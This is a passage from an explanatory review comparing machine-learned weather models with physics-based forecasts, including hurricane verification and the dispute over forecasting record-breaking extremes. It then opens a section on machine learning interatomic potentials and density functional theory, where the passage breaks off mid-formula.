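The first term lowers the loss when both forecasts are close to the real weather, and the second lowers it when they differ from each other. In the wind example, two forecasts of 20 give a loss of 10, while two forecasts each chosen at random from 10 and 30 give an average loss of 5. This loss therefore trains the network to produce each possible outcome about as often as it occurs, instead of a blurred average.

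The loss scores every variable at every place separately, so a forecast can score well even if its values do not fit together across the map. To test whether they do, Alet and colleagues averaged the forecasts over regions between 120 and 3,828 km across. WeatherNext 2 had an 8.7% lower CRPS than GenCast on these averages, which suggests that it learns how the weather in neighbouring places varies together. The researchers suspect it learns this because the same 32 random numbers affect every part of the globe. However, some humidity forecasts contained faint honeycomb patterns from the network's internal mesh, and one of the trained networks produced unstable forecasts, so the developers replaced it.

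### How the lead over the physics-based ensemble grew

GenCast's developers tested it on the weather of 2019, and it had a lower CRPS than the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. They scored GenCast against the ERA5 reanalysis but the IFS ensemble against ECMWF's operational analysis. Alet and colleagues later scored an operational version of GenCast and the IFS ensemble against the same ECMWF analysis for all of 2023, and GenCast still had the better scores.

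In a test on the same year, with 56 ensemble members for each model, WeatherNext 2 had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the targets. The improvement averaged 6.5% and was at most 18%.

Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026 and now uses it in Search and Maps (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). In *WeatherNext 3* (2026), Rasp, Babenko and colleagues tested a version trained on data through 2023 against the weather of 2024. Its error above the surface, measured by CRPS, was roughly 5% lower than that of WeatherNext 2, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. It beat the IFS ensemble by a larger margin.

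| Comparison | Test period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast and the IFS ensemble | 2019 | GenCast better on 97.2% of targets |
| WeatherNext 2 and GenCast | 2023 | CRPS 6.5% lower on average |
| WeatherNext 3 and WeatherNext 2 | 2024 | CRPS about 5% lower above the surface |
| WeatherNext 3 and ECMWF's learned ensemble | July 1 to August 11, 2026 | CRPS about 10% lower in the first week |

The last comparison used both systems' live forecasts. It covered only six weeks, and Rasp and colleagues warn against reading much into the smaller differences.

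The biggest margins over the physics-based ensemble are for conditions at the ground. At weather stations that WeatherNext 3 had not seen in training, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than that of the IFS ensemble at short lead times. Part of this gap comes from the choice of baseline, because WeatherNext 3 learns from thousands of other stations how local readings differ from a grid-cell average, while the IFS forecasts were corrected only for altitude. The statistical corrections that weather services normally apply would probably narrow the gap.

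The measured gain for rain depends even more on the reference data. WeatherNext 3 reduced CRPS at short lead times by up to 60% when scored against a satellite-based rainfall product, up to 30% against US radar and up to 10% against rain gauges. The satellite product was one of the model's training targets, so the other two figures are better evidence of the model's accuracy.

### What weather services run

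ECMWF made its own learned model, AIFS, operational on February 25, 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one GPU. At the launch, ECMWF reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. The energy figure compares forecasts of unequal detail, because AIFS uses a grid of about 0.25° and the physics-based model uses a finer one of about 0.1°.

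An ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed in July 2025. It trains on a variant of CRPS and produces 51 forecasts, 50 of which start from the varied states that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble. ECMWF reports in its newsletter that learned forecasts outperform physics-based ones on many variables and change less from one run to the next. AIFS is better than the physics model at predicting temperature and wind near the ground, especially in Europe. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS*, Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) added waves, sea ice and the ocean surface to AIFS and gained about a day of lead time over the physics-based systems on nearly all of these variables.

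The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced a learned global model, AIGFS, in December 2025. NOAA built it from GraphCast and trained it further on its own analyses. By NOAA's figures, a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing power of the Global Forecast System (GFS), its physics-based counterpart. NOAA also launched a learned ensemble, which it credits with 18 to 24 hours of extra lead time over its physics-based ensemble. Early versions of AIGFS predicted hurricane tracks well but intensity less accurately than traditional models did, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Weather Models Go Operational* (2026).

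Both services still run their physics models, mainly because AIFS and AIGFS, like GraphCast, need physics-based analyses for training and to start each forecast. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in May 2026, Rasp and colleagues included more than five months of data from the new version in WeatherNext 3's training. The physics models also provide finer detail and may be safer to rely on for record-breaking events.

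Another reason is that a network can break physical rules. An early version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from convective clouds than from all clouds combined. Moldovan and colleagues added final layers that make such values impossible, and the rain forecasts also became more accurate. They did not add a constraint to conserve mass or energy, which the equations of a physics model can do.

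The two approaches also make different errors, so combining them can produce better forecasts than either alone. NOAA runs a third system that merges its learned and physics-based ensembles, and the merged ensemble outperformed both in NOAA's tests.

### Hurricane tracks in 2025 and 2026

Live hurricane forecasts are a blind test. Forecasters predict a storm's track (the path of its centre) and its intensity (its highest sustained wind speed). Large-scale air currents steer the storm, so global models traditionally gave the best track forecasts. Intensity depends on processes near the storm's core, so forecasters relied on specialised models with much finer grids to predict it.

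Google's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, predicts both. It uses the same method as WeatherNext 2 and was trained on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to Google DeepMind. The company released its forecasts publicly in June 2025, early in that year's hurricane season.

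In the 2025 Atlantic season, the five-day track error of Google's model averaged 165 nautical miles (306 km), 54% lower than the 360 (667 km) for GFS. TechSpot reported these preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. They cover all 13 named storms through the end of October. GFS is only one physics model, but Google DeepMind's own comparison for 2023 to 2025 also shows that its model had lower three-day track errors than the IFS ensemble.

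The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) is a harder baseline because its forecasters combine many models with their own judgment. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) describes verification data for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, 2026. Google's model had the lowest track errors of all publicly available models in the comparison, and its five-day error was up to 30% lower than the NHC's. The comparison did not include ECMWF's physics model or AIFS.

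The NHC's forecasters began using Google's model in 2025, which should have brought their forecasts closer to the model's, so the NHC's result does not show how accurate physics-based methods are without deep learning. The forecasters also accept some loss of accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that shifts every six hours. Google's model had much lower track errors than the NHC for Hurricane Lowell, which struck parts of Hawaii in September 2026, but the model's early forecasts changed far more from one to the next.

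For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle.

### Hurricane intensity

Google's model has a smaller lead in forecasting intensity. In the 2026 data that Lowry describes, it was about level with the NHC and compared well with NOAA's high-resolution hurricane models. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

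The largest independent test covers 385 tropical cyclones worldwide between June 2022 and May 2026. Researchers at the University at Albany found that Google's model outperformed NOAA's operational hurricane models at every lead time from one to five days, and was comparable to professional forecasters beyond the first day. It predicted rapid intensification, a jump in wind speed within 24 hours, about as reliably as existing tools and with fewer false alarms. These results come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). Three quarters of the period came before the model's public release, so most of the test was retrospective.

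The Albany researchers also found that the model tends to underestimate a storm's peak intensity. Its accuracy varied between ocean basins, and its ensembles were too narrow, so they gave too little probability to unusual outcomes. WeatherNext 3 may not fix the narrow ensembles. Rasp and colleagues found that it forecast track and intensity slightly better than WeatherNext 2, but that its intensity forecasts generally covered an even narrower range.

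Forecasts of individual storms show the same tendency. *FAST-ML*, a 2026 paper on a model that combines physics with machine learning, includes Google's forecasts for comparison. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, the average of the Google ensemble peaked at 114 knots, against an observed 120. Google's model and the combined model both fell short of Hurricane Beryl's peak of 145 knots (269 km/h). These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because ensemble members reach their highest winds at different times, which usually makes their average too low at the peak.

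AIFS had a much larger bias. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, found that its wind speeds for the cyclones of 2025 were almost 29 knots too low on average. They attribute this to a grid too coarse to show the storm's core and to training on squared error, which smooths out the strongest winds. They then trained a second, smaller system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict and correct the errors of AIFS. This cut the bias to about 2 knots and the average error to about 11, statistically no different from Google's model. For rapidly intensifying storms, the error fell from around 70 knots to 23. A learned correction can therefore recover much of the intensity that the coarse grid misses by using the surrounding weather. But every system in the comparison still underestimated the peaks of some rapidly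 intensifying storms.

Good average scores can hide this weakness. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) notes that global CRPS says little about cyclones because most of the globe has none at any given time. Even when the researchers scored only the areas around cyclones, GenCast had a better CRPS but underestimated peak winds by more. They used ERA5 as the reference, which itself tends to underestimate peak intensity, according to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts*, so GenCast's shortfall against the real storms was probably larger.

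### Forecasting directly from observations

A learned model that starts from a physics-based analysis uses old information. ECMWF produces an analysis every six hours, but each one takes time to complete, so the latest is always between 6 and 12 hours old.

WeatherNext 3 reduces the delay by also using satellite images, which arrive every hour. At 14:00 UTC, for example, it can use an image from 13:00, while the latest analysis is from 06:00. It can therefore issue a new forecast every hour, which adds two to three hours of lead time for rain.

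WeatherNext 3 still needs the physics-based analysis. It learned mainly from ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data, and each forecast starts from two atmospheric states that come from the physics model. This dependence is hard to avoid where weather stations are sparse. In places such as the Andes and the Himalayas, WeatherNext 3's temperature forecasts had strong biases, which Rasp and colleagues reduced by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour, with values from the physics-based analyses.

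ECMWF's experimental system AI-DOP goes further and uses no physics-based analysis, either for training or as a starting point. As ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains, the network takes in the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour blocks, builds an internal representation of the atmosphere and predicts what the instruments will measure next. Its inputs include satellite soundings and data from weather balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, but they are only a limited part of what ECMWF receives.

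A prototype of AI-DOP has run every day on live data since 2026, with one version at a resolution of about 100 km and another at about 30 km. It can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest observations. AI-DOP shows that a forecasting system can run without a physics model, but ECMWF has not yet made it operational. Both AIFS and the IFS ensemble still start from the physics-based analysis.

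## Record-breaking weather: a dispute over which method is better

A record-breaking event exceeds every earlier value for the same place and time of year. Physical equations apply to such events as they do to ordinary weather. A neural network learns from past weather, which includes nothing that extreme for that place and time of year, so it might fail when people most need a warning.

In April 2026, researchers reported that HRES, the European physics model, predicted record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and two other networks. Researchers have since argued that this result depends heavily on the choice of score, the reference data and the type of forecast. When researchers compared ensembles instead of single forecasts, learned models predicted the record heat of 2022 better than the physics-based IFS ensemble. The evidence on wind is mixed, and there is little evidence on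 rain.

### The case for HRES

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, defined records separately for each land grid cell and calendar month. For example, a temperature in July 2020 counted as a heat record if it was higher than every July temperature for that cell in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records were only about one in 1,100 of the values tested, so a model could fail on them and still have an excellent average score. There were far fewer separate weather events than records, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

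The three networks were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks predicted wind more accurately. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first five days. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

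Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, ran a similar comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and found that HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast. Two days ahead, the RMSE on heat records was 0.87 °C for HRES and 1.42 °C for GraphCast. On cold records it was 1.25 and 2.00 °C, and on wind records 1.16 and 1.59 metres per second. They scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis and GraphCast against ERA5, as Zhang and colleagues did in their main test.

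The networks in Zhang and colleagues' study also predicted too few records, and they generally predicted temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather beat the old record, while HRES's error on cold records hardly changed. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this pattern to an implicit ceiling near the most extreme values in the training data.

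The test design put HRES at a disadvantage because the forecasts started at midnight and noon UTC, when ERA5 gave the networks later observations than HRES had. Zhang and colleagues also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring every model against ECMWF's analysis. HRES was again more accurate, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned it on analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year.

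Tandon's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (2026) reports that Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) says the researchers recommend running both kinds of model in parallel.

### The forecaster's dilemma

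The main objection to this study is that its headline comparison covers only cases where a record was broken. Suppose a town's record high for July is 40 °C. In one ten-day period, two days reach 42 °C and the other eight reach 36 °C. A careful forecaster predicts 41 and 38 °C for the two hot days and 36 °C for the rest. An alarmist predicts 42 °C every day.

A hit is a predicted record that occurs, a miss is a record that occurs but was not predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted record that does not occur.

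| | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1 | 2 |
| Misses | 1 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| RMSE on the two record days | 2.9 °C | 0 °C |
| RMSE on all ten days | 1.3 °C | 5.4 °C |

A forecaster who exaggerates can score well on record-breaking days but scores badly once false alarms count. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and demonstrated it with simulated data. They compared the best possible forecast with a copy that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the copy. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the copy had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

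HRES predicts records far more often than the networks do, though not excessively. Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, counted hits, misses and false alarms for 2022. They started all models from ECMWF's analysis and pooled all lead times. The table includes Aurora, a newer network than GraphCast. The miss rate is the share of actual records that a model failed to predict, and the false alarm ratio is the share of its predicted records that did not occur.

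| Records | Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.94 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
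| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES caught more of the heat records partly because it predicted 50% more of them than occurred. It did not overpredict cold or wind records in this way. GraphCast missed nine in ten wind records, and although it predicted few, a larger share of its predictions were wrong than of HRES's. A user who needs to know about every possible storm would prefer HRES, while one who would lose a lot of money from a needless shutdown might prefer Aurora.

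The score that put HRES last at longer lead times penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and false alarms accounted for 65% to 86% of HRES's total score. It also rewards forecasts of the mean, which favours networks trained on squared error.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the dilemma. In one check, they compared HRES with the operational GraphCast only where both models had predicted a record, a selection that does not depend on the outcome. HRES again had lower errors, so the dilemma does not fully explain their main result, although it does weaken it.

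### A mean forecast and a single run

GraphCast and HRES also produce different kinds of forecast. GraphCast tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES computes a single one.

In the earlier wind example, where 10 and 30 metres per second were equally likely, suppose the old record is 25. Over 100 such days, about 50 will set a record. A forecast of the mean, 20, never predicts a record, so it has about 50 misses and no hits or false alarms. A physics run that is equally likely to give 10 or 30 predicts about 50 records, which is the right number, but only about half fall on the right days. It therefore has about 25 hits, 25 misses and 25 false alarms.

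Both forecasts contain the same information about the weather, so the difference in hits comes entirely from the type of forecast. A count of predicted records therefore cannot show which model represents extremes better.

The errors could also grow with the size of the record without any ceiling. Suppose a day's high will be 35, 37, 39 or 41 °C, with equal probability. The ideal mean forecast is 38 °C. On days hotter than 38 °C, the average high is 40 °C, so the forecast looks 2 degrees too low. On days hotter than 40 °C, it looks 3 degrees too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove the general case. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found would therefore appear even in an ideal mean forecast, although a real ceiling could add to it.

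Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, go further and attribute the low errors of HRES on records to its being a single run, which does not shrink towards the mean. This explanation seems incomplete. If a run is drawn at random from the possible outcomes, independently of the actual outcome y, then

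expected squared error = variance of the possible outcomes + (mean − y)².

The error of a mean forecast has only the second term, so the mean forecast does better than a random run even on record days. In the wind example, its RMSE on those days is 10, compared with about 14 for the random run.

HRES must therefore differ from a random run in some other way. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble average for more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random run would do so only about half the time. HRES may have better information about those days, since its grid was finer than the ensemble's in 2022. It may also tend to predict too much heat, as its surplus of predicted heat records suggests, or share local biases with the ECMWF analysis used as the truth.

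In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted both kinds of forecast into probabilities using the same method, developed by Gneiting and colleagues. They then scored each model's probabilities of values beyond the record on all days, so false alarms counted.

GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time in 2020, including heavy rain. This shows that GraphCast's forecasts contained useful information about extremes even when their raw values were too mild. But the researchers fitted the conversion to the same forecasts they scored, so a user in 2020 could not have achieved quite the same accuracy. The main test also used ERA5 as the truth. In the October study of 2022, which used ECMWF's analysis instead, HRES did best on this score at short lead times and had no consistent advantage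 at longer ones.

### Two versions of the truth

ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis are both estimates of the real weather, and they often disagree about records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis. Only 317,268 appeared in both. The operational analysis has a finer grid and shows more local detail, especially over mountains.

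Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how much this matters for the original dispute. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts for records set in 2020. Each row uses a single dataset both to identify the records and to check the forecasts of all four models.

| Records | Source of the truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
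| Heat (°C) | ECMWF analysis | 1.16 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (°C) | ECMWF analysis | 1.38 | 1.77 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | ECMWF analysis | 1.01 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.48 |

For temperature, the networks do better when tested against ERA5, which they were trained on, and HRES does better when tested against the ECMWF analysis, which comes from the same forecasting system as HRES. For wind, HRES does better even on ERA5, which should favour the networks, so its advantage on observed wind records is harder to dismiss.

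In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored each model against its own reference, but they picked the records from ERA5. The ECMWF analysis tended to be slightly less extreme on those occasions, so HRES had somewhat easier targets. In the coarser comparison, HRES's error on heat records rises from 0.87 to 1.16 °C when the records come from its own analysis. GraphCast's error on ERA5 records is 1.42 °C, so the gap between the two models shrinks by about half. This is only a rough correction, because the models are then tested on different sets of records.

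### Ensembles and the record heat of 2022

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between a mean and a single run, because each ensemble gives a range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land, up to five days ahead, from the IFS ensemble, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. All three systems started from ECMWF's analyses, which the researchers also treated as the truth in their main test.

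Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. During the July 2022 heatwave, London was hotter than every IFS member predicted, even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

These percentages again cover only occasions when a record occurred, so an ensemble with an unnecessarily wide spread would do well on them. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the IFS ensemble, its share of missed records fell to between 9% and 16%, about level with WeatherNext 2, but it then predicted too many records. The large gap in missed records by itself is therefore weak evidence for deep learning.

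The Brier score is a better test because it counts every day. It is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Three days ahead, the score for heat records was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the raw IFS ensemble, 21% lower for GenCast and 14% lower for the corrected IFS ensemble. The corrected version is the fairer baseline because it is closer to what weather services publish. WeatherNext 2 scored about 12% better than that.

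The probabilities from WeatherNext 2 were also reliable on average. Heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as the model predicted, but 1.48 times as often as the raw IFS ensemble predicted.

The result also depends on the reference data. Measured against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. There, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the raw IFS ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. But about half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles had forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS ensemble.

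### Cold, wind and larger records

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat, cold and wind in 2022. Their main score was CRPS restricted to values beyond the old record. Measured against ERA5, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the IFS ensemble on heat two days ahead, and 34% to 41% better on cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2% to 10% on heat and 9% to 17% on cold. On wind, three learned ensembles were 16% to 19% better two days ahead, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

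Much of the improvement in heat forecasts came from days without a record. For WeatherNext 2, such days accounted for about 99% of the improvement in two-day forecasts. On days with a heat record, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the IFS ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is useful because people stop responding to warnings that keep proving wrong, but it is different from predicting more of the heatwaves that occur.

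The researchers also looked at records that beat the old one by at least twice the typical year-to-year variation in the local monthly extreme. For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage two days ahead grew to between 55% and 62%. This is evidence against a ceiling, but only 28 cases were that extreme, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble also predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so much of the learned ensembles' advantage again came from avoiding false alarms. Differences between ERA5 and the climate of the IFS model may explain part of that overprediction.

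There is clearer evidence for cold that a learned model can predict large records when they happen. On the 203 cases of extreme cold, WeatherNext 2 had an average score of 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the IFS ensemble. For wind, WeatherNext 2 lost its advantage on the largest records at longer lead times. Ten days ahead, its Brier score for them was 21% worse than the IFS ensemble's.

The three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the IFS ensemble on ordinary heat records when scored against ECMWF's analysis, although most did better on the largest records. WeatherNext 2, which was fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses, did not have this problem with temperature in general. A learned ensemble's success on records therefore depends partly on how well its training data match the data used to evaluate it.

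### Other hazards and a warmer climate

For heat over land in 2022, the best learned ensembles gave better probabilities of a record than the physics-based ensemble, both when checked against ECMWF's analysis and when checked against weather station measurements. This largely settles which method was better in practice that year. It is weaker evidence about other years, and ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid.

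Forecasts beyond ten days are less certain. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six networks at lead times of 10 to 15 days. Several matched or beat physics-based forecasts of temperature, but most underestimated peak heat, and the IFS correctly forecast a larger share of extreme heat than any of them. That share does not count false alarms, a limitation it shares with other comparisons based only on events that occurred.

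Rain is harder to judge, and Zhang and colleagues left it out, because the ERA5 reference data have large regional errors in rainfall. They do mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar weather elsewhere. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* also credits learning from other regions.

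A temperature of 40 °C was a record for London but is ordinary in many hotter places, and GraphCast applies the same learned rules everywhere on Earth. A network can therefore predict a local record without extrapolating beyond its training data. Climate change may eventually produce weather with no close precedent anywhere, and tests based on local records cannot show how well a network would predict it.

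Researchers could get closer to an answer by removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the network and testing whether it can still predict them. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest training networks on extreme events simulated by physics-based climate models, which would make the networks more dependent on physics.

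## Atomistic simulation: machine learning potentials and density functional theory

Atomistic simulation predicts how a molecule or material behaves by modeling its individual atoms. The main physics-based method is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of the energy of a set of atoms. A machine learning potential is a model trained on DFT calculations to predict the energy and the forces on the atoms much faster.

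GraphCast could become more accurate than a physics model because observations had corrected its training data. Most machine learning potentials learn from density functional theory (DFT) alone, so their advantage over it is mainly speed. On systems of roughly 100 to 200 atoms, measured speedups range from almost nothing to more than 10,000 times, and they grow quickly with system size. Machine learning potentials are more accurate than hand-built potentials, the simple formulas that researchers use when DFT is too slow.

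### Why simulations need the forces so often

The positions of the atoms determine the energy E of the system. The force on atom i is the slope of that energy with respect to the atom's position rᵢ:

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ.

The minus sign means the force points towards lower energy. For example, a chemical bond behaves roughly like a spring with energy ½k(r − r₀)², where r is its length and r₀ its natural length. With k = 30 electronvolts (eV) per square ångström, stretching the bond by 0.1 Å raises the energy by 0.15 eV and produces a force of 3 eV/Å that pulls the atoms back together.

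Molecular dynamics uses these forces to move the atoms according to Newton's laws. In each time step Δt, an atom of mass m and velocity v moves to

r(t + Δt) = r(t) + vΔt + ½(F/m)Δt².

The program then calculates the forces at the new positions, updates the velocities and repeats. The fastest bonds vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds, so each time step can last only about 1 femtosecond. Simulating one nanosecond therefore takes about a million force calculations, and many simulations, including those of binding in free energy perturbation, must cover several nanoseconds or more.

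Weiske, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics makes a difference*, report how long this takes with DFT. They studied how an organic molecule attaches to a silicon surface, using time steps of half a femtosecond. Each step took 3.6 core-hours, or about 54 seconds on 240 processor cores. A run of 10 picoseconds took about 12 days, and a nanosecond would have taken more than three years.

### How a DFT calculation works

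The Schrödinger equation determines the energy of the electrons, but the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with their number. A water molecule has ten electrons, so its wavefunction depends on 30 coordinates. Storing it with ten grid points per coordinate would take 10³⁰ numbers. DFT works instead with the electron density ρ, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are, so storing it at the same resolution takes only 1,000 numbers.

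DFT writes the energy of the electrons as a sum of four terms:

E[ρ] = T[ρ] + E_nuclei[ρ] + E_Coulomb[ρ] + E_xc[ρ].

T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not interact. E_nuclei is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and E_Coulomb is the energy of the ordinary electric repulsion within the electron cloud. The last term, the exchange-correlation functional, covers the remaining quantum effects. An exact functional exists in principle, but nobody knows its form, so every practical calculation uses an approximation.

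The calculation itself is a loop:

1. Guess a density, usually by adding up the densities of isolated atoms.
2. From this density, calculate the average electric and quantum potential that each electron experiences.
3. Solve a one-electron equation in this potential to obtain a set of orbitals, the possible states of a single electron.
4. Fill the orbitals of lowest energy with the available electrons and add up their densities.
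5. Compare the result with the density from step 1. If they differ, return to step 2 with an improved density.

Once the density stops changing, the program calculates the energy and the forces. In molecular dynamics, it must repeat the whole loop after every time step, although the previous density provides a good first guess.

Computing time grows so fast because of step 3. The program builds each orbital from M simple functions, which turns the equation into an M × M matrix problem that takes about M³ operations to solve. Doubling the number of atoms doubles M, so the work increases about eightfold. *CHIPS-FF* (2024), a benchmark of machine learning potentials, notes that this makes large-scale DFT studies of defects, surfaces and interfaces impractical.

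The accuracy of density functional theory depends on the choice of approximate functional. Luise, Huang and colleagues point out in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) that researchers must choose among hundreds. Semi-local functionals use only the density and related quantities at each point. They typically have errors of a few percent in a crystal's atomic spacing, stiffness and cohesive energy, according to *Implementation of the hybrid exchange-correlation functionals in the SIESTA code* (2026). They also suffer from self-interaction error, in which an electron partly repels itself. Hybrid functionals reduce this error by mixing in an exact calculation of one quantum effect, but the computation they require grows with at least the fourth power of system size.

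### Hand-built potentials

A hand-built potential skips the electrons and gives the energy directly as a formula in the atoms' positions. The Lennard-Jones potential, which works well for gases such as argon, assigns each pair of atoms at distance r the energy

E(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶].

The first term makes atoms repel each other when they are too close, and the second makes them attract each other at longer range. Researchers fit the constants ε and σ to experiments or quantum calculations. More elaborate formulas exist for other materials. In the embedded atom method (EAM), for example, the energy of a metal atom also depends on how densely its neighbours surround it. In the modified version, MEAM, the energy also depends on the angles between neighbours.

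These formulas need so little computation that they can simulate billions of atoms, as *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (2026) notes, but developing one takes chemical and physical intuition. Each one usually works for only a narrow range of materials. Common potentials for biological molecules, for instance, give each atom a fixed type according to its bonds, so they cannot describe a reaction that breaks those bonds. Reactive versions exist, but researchers must adjust them for each new system.

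### How a machine learning potential works

A machine learning potential replaces the formula with a flexible function that has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. In principle, it could take the positions of all the atoms as one long input, and early versions did. This limited them to small molecules and similarly simple systems. In 2007 Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello instead wrote the total energy as a sum of atomic contributions:

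E = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N.

Each contribution depends only on the neighbours within a cutoff distance, often around 5 or 6 Å. Hand-built potentials had used the same idea for decades. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, credit this step with making machine learning potentials usable for solids and liquids.

The network first needs a description of each atom's surroundings that stays the same when the whole system rotates or two identical atoms swap places. One simple example is

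Gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−ηrᵢⱼ²) f(rᵢⱼ),

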